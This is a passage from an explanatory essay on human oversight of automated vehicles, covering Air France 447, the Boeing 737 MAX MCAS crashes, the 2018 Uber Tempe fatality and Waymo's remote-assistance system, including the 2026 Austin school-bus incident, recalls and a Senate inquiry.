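The original fault had lasted only about a minute. All three displayed speeds agreed again, at 185 knots, around the time the aircraft reached the top of its climb.

### The stall warning and the change of mode

The A330's stall warning depends on sensors that need enough airflow to measure the angle of attack, so the designers made the computers discard the readings when all measured speeds were below 60 knots. This prevents false alarms, presumably because an airliner that slow is normally on the runway.

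Flight 447 was falling with its nose so high that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots and were treated as invalid. This silenced the stall warning, which had been sounding for 54 seconds, just as the captain entered the cockpit. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, which was the correct response, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he reacted by pulling back, and the warning stopped. Anyone who trusted the warning would have thought that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall.

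The BEA considers that it was probably too late to save the aircraft when the captain returned. The cut-out does not explain why the pilots ignored the warning during the 54 seconds when it worked properly. The BEA offers several possible reasons. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, so the pilots may not have picked out another sound. Two brief stall warnings just after the disconnection may have made the later one seem false. The pilot flying may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of excessive speed, which pilots learn to fear. The main warning display showed a maximum speed but no minimum.

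He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. That is true in normal law, where the computers keep the wing below its stalling angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate law, the same pull can stall the aircraft. Human factors researchers call this kind of mistake a mode error, in which the operator acts as if the system were in one mode when it is in another. Mode errors are a common cause of automation surprise, in which an automated system does something its user did not expect.

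The monitoring pilot had read the words "alternate law" aloud, but the pilot flying could hardly have felt the difference through the stick. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds the nose up as the speed falls has to pull further and further back, but an A330 in this version of alternate law can slow into a stall without anyone touching the stick.

The flight director, a pair of green crossbars that show a pilot which way to steer, may also have added to the confusion. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and returned without any action by the crew. Just before the continuous stall warning, they returned in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them, but this is an inference because the recorder did not store the bars' position.

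### Responsibility for the accident

The BEA investigates accidents without assigning blame, but it did identify the crew's errors. The pilot flying made abrupt and excessive inputs, the monitoring pilot was slow to notice the climb, and neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, although both had said the speeds were wrong.

Their training had not prepared them well for this. Neither had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls in the simulator at around 10,000 feet, where the margin is wider, and had known what was coming. Each had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise within the previous six months, but in that scenario the airspeed readings disagreed without triggering any warning messages. The many messages on flight 447 listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of normal law, but did not mention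 airspeed, even though the computers had detected the disagreement that caused these losses.

Display design matters because a person taking over needs to know the cause of a failure. On Air France 447, the monitoring pilot could learn from the messages what he had lost, but he had to deduce why, and he was not watching the aircraft's climb while he read them.

The BEA studied earlier cases in which crews had lost their speed readings in cruise. Like the crew of flight 447, those crews had not used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard the stall warning had found it surprising and irrelevant. It would therefore be unfair to treat the confusion on flight 447 as unusual incompetence. But the earlier crews had stayed close to their flight paths, while the pilot flying flight 447 kept pulling back on the stick. The BEA could only suggest explanations for this.

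Air France and Airbus had known about the icing for some time. The airline had begun replacing the vulnerable probes in April 2009 and modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. The aviation authorities, Airbus and Air France all believed that the unreliable-airspeed procedure reduced the risk in the meantime, but crews repeatedly failed to use it.

The criminal case lasted much longer than the investigation. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the lower court found errors but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the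 maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

The court listed the companies' faults in *Les fautes retenues* (2026). It held that a general message in the first seconds of the failure, explaining its origin, would have enabled the crew to react properly. It also faulted Airbus for not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident, for underestimating the danger of the probe failure and for being slow to inform airlines. It found that Air France had trained its crews inadequately and had made poor use of its own pilots' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected the argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash.

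Some of the court's findings conflict with earlier technical judgements. The court relied on experts who considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its height when the captain returned, whereas the BEA thought it was probably too late by then. The court also held that Airbus should have classed the probe failure as "hazardous" instead of "major". After the accident, test pilots from the European regulator tried multiple probe blockages in a simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. Test pilots who expect a failure may react differently from a surprised crew at night, so their result does not show that the court was wrong.

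France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This is a legal finding of fault, and the pilot's inputs remain part of the physical explanation. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, and Air France said it would appeal too.

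### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack they produce extra lift that tends to raise the nose further. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, so that the new aircraft would handle like the older ones.

A 737 pilot raises or lowers the nose with a control column, which moves hinged panels at the back of the horizontal tail. The tail itself, called the stabiliser, can also tilt. Pilots trim the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser, normally with a thumb switch, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The stabiliser is much larger than the hinged panels, so if it tilts too far the wrong way, a pilot may be unable to hold the nose up even by pulling as hard as possible.

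MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds at a time. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was too high. A pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switch, but it started again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

This makes sense when the sensor works, because lowering the nose reduces the measured angle of attack and MCAS stops. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, the measured angle stays high and MCAS keeps activating. Suppose it tilts the stabiliser nose-down by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses 2 degrees. After four rounds, the stabiliser is 2 degrees further nose-down than it started, even though the pilot has responded to every movement.

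The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one of them, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Pulling back on the control column stopped other automatic nose-down trim on the 737, but not MCAS. To disable MCAS, the pilots had to use two switches that cut power to the trim motor.

Boeing thought pilots could manage without knowing about MCAS because they already had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which told them to use the stabiliser trim cutout switches whatever the cause. The company assumed that a crew would recognise the problem immediately and could override it without exceptional skill or strength.

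### The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews

The first test of this assumption went fairly well. On 28 October 2018, mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a replacement sensor to one of its MAX aircraft. A repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, Malaysiakini reported, and the mechanics had probably not tested it when they installed it. On the next flight, MCAS began trimming the nose down. The crew had never heard of the system, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit helped them. The captain used the cut-out switches, and they flew on to Jakarta.

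The crew's defect report was incomplete. As KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) records, the fault remained, and the next crew took off with it the following morning as flight 610. (KNKT is Indonesia's transport safety committee.)

As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the 737's stall warning. The speeds and altitudes on the two pilots' displays disagreed. A message should have appeared showing that the angle-of-attack sensors also disagreed, but this alert did not work on this aircraft. The pilots asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed and looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. This was a reasonable response to what they saw, but the checklist did not cover the stabiliser.

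Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began trimming the nose down. The captain countered it with the thumb switch more than 20 times and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, so each MCAS cycle left the aircraft trimmed further nose-down. Near the end the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, but the nose kept dropping. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

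The crew had the means to stop MCAS throughout the flight, and the captain repeatedly overrode it. He apparently did not realise that the same system would activate again each time. Knowing this would have given him good reason to cut the power to the trim motor, or at least to warn the first officer. A runaway stabiliser usually keeps moving, but this one stopped whenever he corrected it. The trim wheels beside the pilots' knees also turn automatically in normal flight, so their movement alone did not reveal a fault.

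The previous crew stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit who was free to watch while the other two flew. Because the override worked only when someone guessed the right cause, it was much less dependable than Boeing had assumed.

Pilots knew more about MCAS by the second accident. Boeing had told all MAX operators about it four months earlier, as the US NTSB pointed out, and the American regulator had issued an emergency directive. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. Something, most likely a bird, knocked the vane off the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor. The captain's control column shook, the left and right airspeed readings disagreed, and after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down.

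This crew identified the trim problem and used the cut-out switches. They then tried to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel, but the engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew evidently switched the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

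Knowing that MCAS existed was therefore not enough. The crew also had to stop it early, control their speed and keep the motor off while several other warnings were active. Pilots can learn from a bulletin that a system exists, but reading it does not give them practice in recognising the system under those conditions.

Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian authorities named the repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB and the BEA then took the unusual step of publishing their own comments, Flightradar24 reported. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who had later worked for Airbus, argued that the investigation should have looked further into why the crew failed to take effective action. His criticism is fair and need not excuse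 Boeing. To learn whether a warning or procedure works, investigators have to ask why competent people did not respond to it as the designers expected.

### Changes to the software and to training

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it operates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never trims further than a pilot can counter with the control column. Boeing also updated the crew manuals and pilot training.

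The limit on the trim matters most if the other safeguards fail. A pilot who feels the nose drop will pull back before knowing the cause, and in the revised design this is enough to keep control. The two-sensor rule makes MCAS switch itself off when its data seem unreliable. The A330's autopilot also switched itself off on flight 447, but losing MCAS is less disruptive. MCAS is meant for unusual situations, and without it the pilot continues flying by hand, whereas losing the A330's autopilot and protections gave the pilots a new and difficult task.

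After flight 447, Air France added simulator sessions in which crews flew at high altitude in alternate law and practised approaching a stall with the warning sounding. American and European regulators later required airline pilots to train in recovering from stalls and other upsets. Such training gives pilots experience they rarely get at work. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, the phases in which airline pilots do most of their manual flying.

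Simulator practice does not fully prepare pilots for surprise. Pilots who know that a session is about stalls are ready to recognise one. The BEA recommended including surprise in training scenarios, but an instructor can only partly reproduce it, because the crew still know that they are in a simulator and that something will probably go wrong.

The BEA also recommended changes that would leave crews with less to work out. It asked regulators to consider a dedicated message for this kind of failure, a visual stall warning alongside the sound, and a display of the angle of attack. It asked them to review the flight director's automatic return and the stall warning's behaviour at very low speeds. With these changes, better training would still help, but it would no longer have to compensate for a warning that stops when the stall gets worse.

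### Protections with and without an override

Airbus and Boeing have traditionally differed on whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority. In an Airbus under normal law, the design prevents a pilot from using the stick to exceed the limits on pitch, bank and angle of attack. Boeing's computer-controlled airliners, such as the 777, make the controls heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it. The original MCAS departed from that tradition, since the pilot could not stop it by pulling harder. The MAX accidents are therefore poor evidence against protections that a pilot can override.

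A firm limit is most useful when the crew has no time to be precise. A crew about to hit a mountain can pull the stick fully back and the computers will limit the climb to the steepest that is safe, while a crew without this protection has to judge how hard it can pull without stalling. Flight 447 supports the case for such limits in one respect, because the pilot's pull on the stick could not have stalled the aircraft if normal law had remained active.

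But the limit depends on sensors. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched down in cruise after a faulty unit sent false angle-of-attack data to the flight-control computers. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. More than a hundred people were hurt, although the crew landed safely. In such a case it is valuable for a pilot to be able to override the computer, provided the pilot's understanding of the situation is more accurate than the computer's data.

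Neither approach can avoid this condition. The designer of a firm limit must decide what happens when the sensors disagree. If the limit stays in force, the computer may act on false data. If the computer withdraws it, as on flight 447, the pilot loses the protection when the instruments are hardest to interpret. An override leaves more to the pilot's judgement, but a confused pilot can use it to do the wrong thing.

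These failures occurred during a long period in which flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, researchers at MIT, estimated in 2024 that airline passengers' worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX accidents. Automation accounts for only part of this improvement, since engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and crew training also improved. Even so, a return to much more manual flying would probably cause more deaths, because it would bring back errors that computers now prevent. Accident records understate this benefit because when normal law prevents a stall, the flight usually lands safely and nobody investigates it.

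The same statistics cannot settle the dispute between Airbus and Boeing, because fatal accidents are now rare and the two companies' aircraft differ in more than their protections, including age, routes and operators.

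## The safety driver and the remote assistant in self-driving cars

A person supervising a self-driving car on a city street may have only a few seconds to work out what is wrong, whereas the pilots of flight 447 had more than four minutes. Developers have used people in two ways. A safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road all the time and takes over when the car makes a mistake. A remote assistant sits in an office, follows no car in particular and answers when one sends a question. Using a safety driver is management by exception, because the car keeps going unless the driver steps in. Remote assistance is closer to management by consent, at least when the car stops and waits for the answer.

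Safety drivers and remote assistants have both failed in well-documented cases. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

### The crash in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and driving software. The software did all the driving on routes the company had already mapped. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, going about 44 miles per hour with one operator on board. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the collision from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by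 Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, from about 350 feet away. With full braking, it could have stopped in 2.1 seconds. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and with it the prediction of where she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
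| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

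Uber's software needed at least two of the woman's positions to tell which way she was moving, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. It then treated her as a new, stationary object. If the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane like other traffic. It could predict that someone would cross in the middle of a block only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Although she was walking across the road the whole time, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

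At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber was worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The software therefore delayed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could do on that road. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to tell the operator that it had begun. Afterwards, the software braked up to its limit only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would make the impact slower and less likely to kill.

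The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real car might have avoided fewer collisions, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British car safety organisation, also found that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down a great deal.

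Uber in effect relied on the operator for emergency braking. She could stop the car at any moment by touching the pedal, turning the wheel or pressing a button. She had a clear view of the road, but the car would not alert her in time to act.

### The operator and the empty seat

A camera facing the driver's seat showed that the safety driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving glancing towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed that she had not touched it.

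The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view.

Uber had recently made this lapse more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The second person could also notice hazards, and their presence had reminded the first to keep watching. The remaining operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

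Uber had an inward-facing camera in every car, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and the company had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

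### Why long, uneventful watching fails

The half-hour limit on vigilance that Bainbridge described goes back to the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied in the 1940s why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and press a key when it occasionally made a double step. After a long time watching a pointer that almost always did the same thing, they began to miss more of the double steps, even though these were no harder to see than before.

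The operator of a test car has similar reasons to stop looking. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing happened. Someone who looks away without harm learns that looking away is safe. Better software reinforces this belief because the operator can look away safely more times between failures. Similarly, participants in the flight simulations of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh stopped catching the errors of a routine that was consistently reliable.

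About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, recorded the event and re-engaged the software ten seconds after that. She knew how to take over and did so promptly when alerted, but she did not act on her own initiative by noticing a hazard that the car had not alerted her to.

Vigilance research explains only part of her conduct. Mackworth's participants were trying to watch, whereas she had chosen to play a programme on her phone against company rules. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails. That description combines deliberate distraction with lapses in vigilance, which an employer would handle differently. A rule against phones addresses deliberate distraction, but even an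 operator who obeys it will miss some rare events. The two problems are connected, though, because people with nothing to do look for something to do. The 18 earlier cases had already shown Uber that it could not rely on its rule.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In a simulation, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. A new camera system sounded an alert if the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The camera could detect where operators were looking but not whether they were paying attention, just as Bainbridge's plant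 operators could copy numbers into a log without taking them in.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples was the crash of Air France 447, where early accounts concentrated on the pilots.

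Only the operator faced criminal charges over the Tempe crash. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

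That is the distribution of blame Elish described, but the part about limited control fits less well. Vasquez could have stopped the car with her foot, and she probably would have had time if she had been watching. A 737 MAX pilot held responsible for a system missing from the manual, by contrast, would be taking the blame for something beyond the pilot's power. Vasquez's control was limited in a different sense, because she had no say in the software's braking rules, the decision to disable Volvo's system or the removal of her colleague. A different decision on any one of these might have saved the pedestrian even with Vasquez looking at her phone.

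The idea is therefore more useful for asking who else should have answered for the crash than for deciding whether the operator was innocent. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking, arguing that dozens of routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable and that a term like "automation complacency" places the fault in the operator's mind. "Inevitable" is too strong for a decision to watch television, but Green is right that whoever designs a system that depends on a predictable failure not happening is partly responsible when it does.

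The NTSB does not determine legal blame, so its ranking did not bind the prosecutors. Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the Air France case, the Paris appeal court eventually convicted the airline and the manufacturer.

### How a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. No one watches the road on the car's behalf, so the company relies on the car to detect when it needs a person's help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that when the software is unsure how to proceed, it sends a specific question to a remote assistance agent, who looks at the situation and answers. The software treats the answer as one more piece of information, which it may use or reject, and does all the steering and braking itself.

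Remote agents follow a car only while they are handling its request for help. This spares them the long monitoring that the operator in Tempe failed to sustain, and each request gives them a definite reason to pay attention. However, they join partway through a situation. A safety driver has had the chance to see the last few minutes of road, while an agent has to understand an unfamiliar street from what the car sends.

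As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The 70 included a separate US team that deals with collisions and emergency services. The median one-way signal delay was about 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels roughly 8 feet in the shorter time and 13 feet in the longer. Such delays would matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, but they matter much less when an agent is responding to a stopped car's request for help, because the agent needs far longer than a quarter of a second to assess the scene and decide.

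### The school bus in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives the sequence of events.

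An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus while the car waited for an answer. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

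The agent made a factual mistake, but the question determined how much the mistake would matter. The car's query required the agent only to classify an object, not to judge whether the car should keep waiting or whether children might be about to cross. The software had already linked each answer to an action, so the car would presumably stay if the agent said the signals were active and could go otherwise. Anyone asked directly whether to drive past a bus that was loading children might have looked again before agreeing. A question about signals sounds like a routine labelling task, and an agent who handles many of these may not think of "No" as permission to drive.

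The agent and the car each controlled the premises of the other's decision. The agent steered the car with one word, without giving an order. But the car had selected which fact the agent would consider, so the agent's job was narrower than judging whether it was safe to proceed.

The two mistakes also have very different consequences. If the agent had wrongly answered "Yes", the car would have waited unnecessarily and perhaps annoyed the drivers behind it. The wrong "No" sent it past a bus when children were most likely to be in the road. A designer could therefore require a second agent to confirm any answer that releases a car from a stop it made for safety. The prompt could also state the consequence of each answer. Either change would take extra time, but a stationary car can usually wait.

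Waymo's main safeguard against bad advice from a remote agent is the car's ability to reject it. This did not help in Austin, and it can be expected to be weak in general because a car requests advice when its own evidence is inconclusive. The software can reject advice that would make the car hit something it plainly detects, but it cannot easily correct a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself. The off-switch game, a mathematical model of a machine deciding whether to defer to a person, addresses when a machine should ask at all, given that people also make mistakes.

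The four questions bring out how differently the two cases divided control.

| | Tempe, 2018 | Austin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts an action? | The car drives, and the operator must notice hazards unprompted. | The car stops and sends a question. |
| Who can stop it? | The operator, at any moment. | The car itself. The agent can influence it only through the answer. |
| What does the overseer see? | The whole road, but no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. | One question about a scene the agent has just joined. |
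| How much time is there? | Two to four seconds. | As long as the car is willing to wait. |

The car in Tempe would continue towards the pedestrian unless the safety driver intervened. The car that asked the agent in Michigan for help would probably have stayed where it was without an answer, which was the correct thing to do. Asking for help is therefore safer when the human does nothing, but a wrong answer can still make the car move when it should stay put.

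### The Senate inquiry

Three weeks after the Austin incident, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistants. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises their replies. Its tone is critical of the industry, but most of its facts come from the companies.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help. This is the most serious gap, because without that number outsiders cannot tell whether remote assistants deal with occasional oddities or with much of the ordinary difficulty of driving. They also cannot judge whether a company employs enough assistants.

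Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad, some of them in the Philippines. These overseas assistants make up half of its remote assistance workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300 across the companies that gave figures, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no estimates. Delays matter more at Tesla because, unusually, its assistants can drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

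All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo replied that its software "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited the Austin incident in response. Waymo also argued that network quality matters more than physical distance, and the office responded with Waymo's own figures, which show a longer delay overseas.

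The Austin case supports the objection about bad advice but is weaker evidence for the concerns about licensing and delay, although Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American licence or received outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's overseas licensing policy would not apply and the shorter delay would be typical. The car was stationary in front of a bus that kept its stop arms out, so a delay of 150 milliseconds could hardly have hidden them. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No", but an unclear image, haste or a misunderstanding of the question all seem more likely than the agent's distance from the car.

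### Recalls and investigations

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses before any remote assistant was known to have told one to do so. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, that a software release in August 2025 had changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a bus but then moved off to let it through, because the software had wrongly classified them as blocking its way. Waymo's explanation does not involve remote assistance. The company finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025.

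The Austin incident happened eight weeks after that update. Cars could therefore make the same error, stopping for a bus and then leaving too soon, in at least two ways. Either the software ended the wait on its own, or a person gave it a reason to go. Correcting the software would not necessarily prevent errors that began with a person.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a further inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The inquiry's published description concerns the software and does not mention remote assistance. An inquiry confined to the software could miss part of the cause, since the NTSB has already found that one of the later incidents involved an answer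 from a remote assistant.

Construction zones are the other recurrent problem. After an earlier recall, Waymo returned its cars to freeways in June 2026 with new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the changes also allowed more remote assistance when a car entered a freeway construction zone. This is the only one of these recalls whose remedy explicitly relied on remote assistants. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that cars still entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways throughout the country.

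On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo had already completed the software update for this problem on 6 November. Neither recall, as described, involves a mistake by a remote assistant, and neither do the separate federal investigations into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

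The closed-lane incidents point to a limit of any system in which remote assistants help only when the car requests it. A car that does not recognise a closed lane detects no problem and sends no request, so extra assistants may be of no use until it is already in the lane. A safety driver could in principle notice what the software has missed, but is unlikely to keep watching for long enough.

None of this shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. According to Rivers, the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin. But a fault in the software, or in the wording of its questions, is present in every car in the fleet, while a human driver who passes a bus makes a single mistake.

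### How many cars one person can serve

Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a simple formula to estimate how many each person can handle, a number they call fan-out:

vehicles per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run before it needs a person's attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. If each vehicle can run alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can handle five vehicles, helping the other four while the first runs alone.

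Waymo's figures of 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents give about 43 vehicles per agent. The company has not published how long a request takes, so suppose it takes 30 seconds. Rearranging the formula gives the neglect time:

neglect time = (43 − 1) × 30 seconds = 1,260 seconds = 21 minutes

Each car must therefore run for an average of at least 21 minutes between requests, or the agents cannot keep up. For cars on the road, this interval can be a little shorter because some of the 3,000 will be parked or charging, but it must be a little longer if some of the 70 agents are busy with collisions.

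The result also shows that the size of the workforce is a poor measure of the cars' independence. Working without a pause, 70 agents could answer about 1.4 million half-minute requests a week. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week in early 2026, so this would be enough for a request every three miles. The real rate may be far lower, but it can't be determined without the number that the companies withheld from Markey.

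Interaction time depends on the question the car sends. An agent can decide quickly whether a bus has its signals on, but needs longer to judge whether it is safe to pass. If the broader question took 90 seconds and the cars still ran for 21 minutes between requests, each agent could serve only 15 vehicles, and Waymo would need about 200 agents instead of 70. A company that wants to save on staff therefore has a reason to keep its questions narrow, and the Austin incident illustrates the risk of doing so.

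Requests arrive irregularly, but the formula assumes that each one comes just as the agent finishes the last. If an agent's time is fully booked on average, a queue forms whenever two cars need help at once, and the agent has no idle time later to clear it. A company must keep some agents idle to avoid this, so the practical fan-out is always lower than the formula gives. Pooling agents helps because a request can go to whichever agent is free, but only if cars run into trouble independently of one another.

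On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm before crossing. So many cars asked at about the same time that a backlog of requests formed. Cars waited at junctions for answers and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

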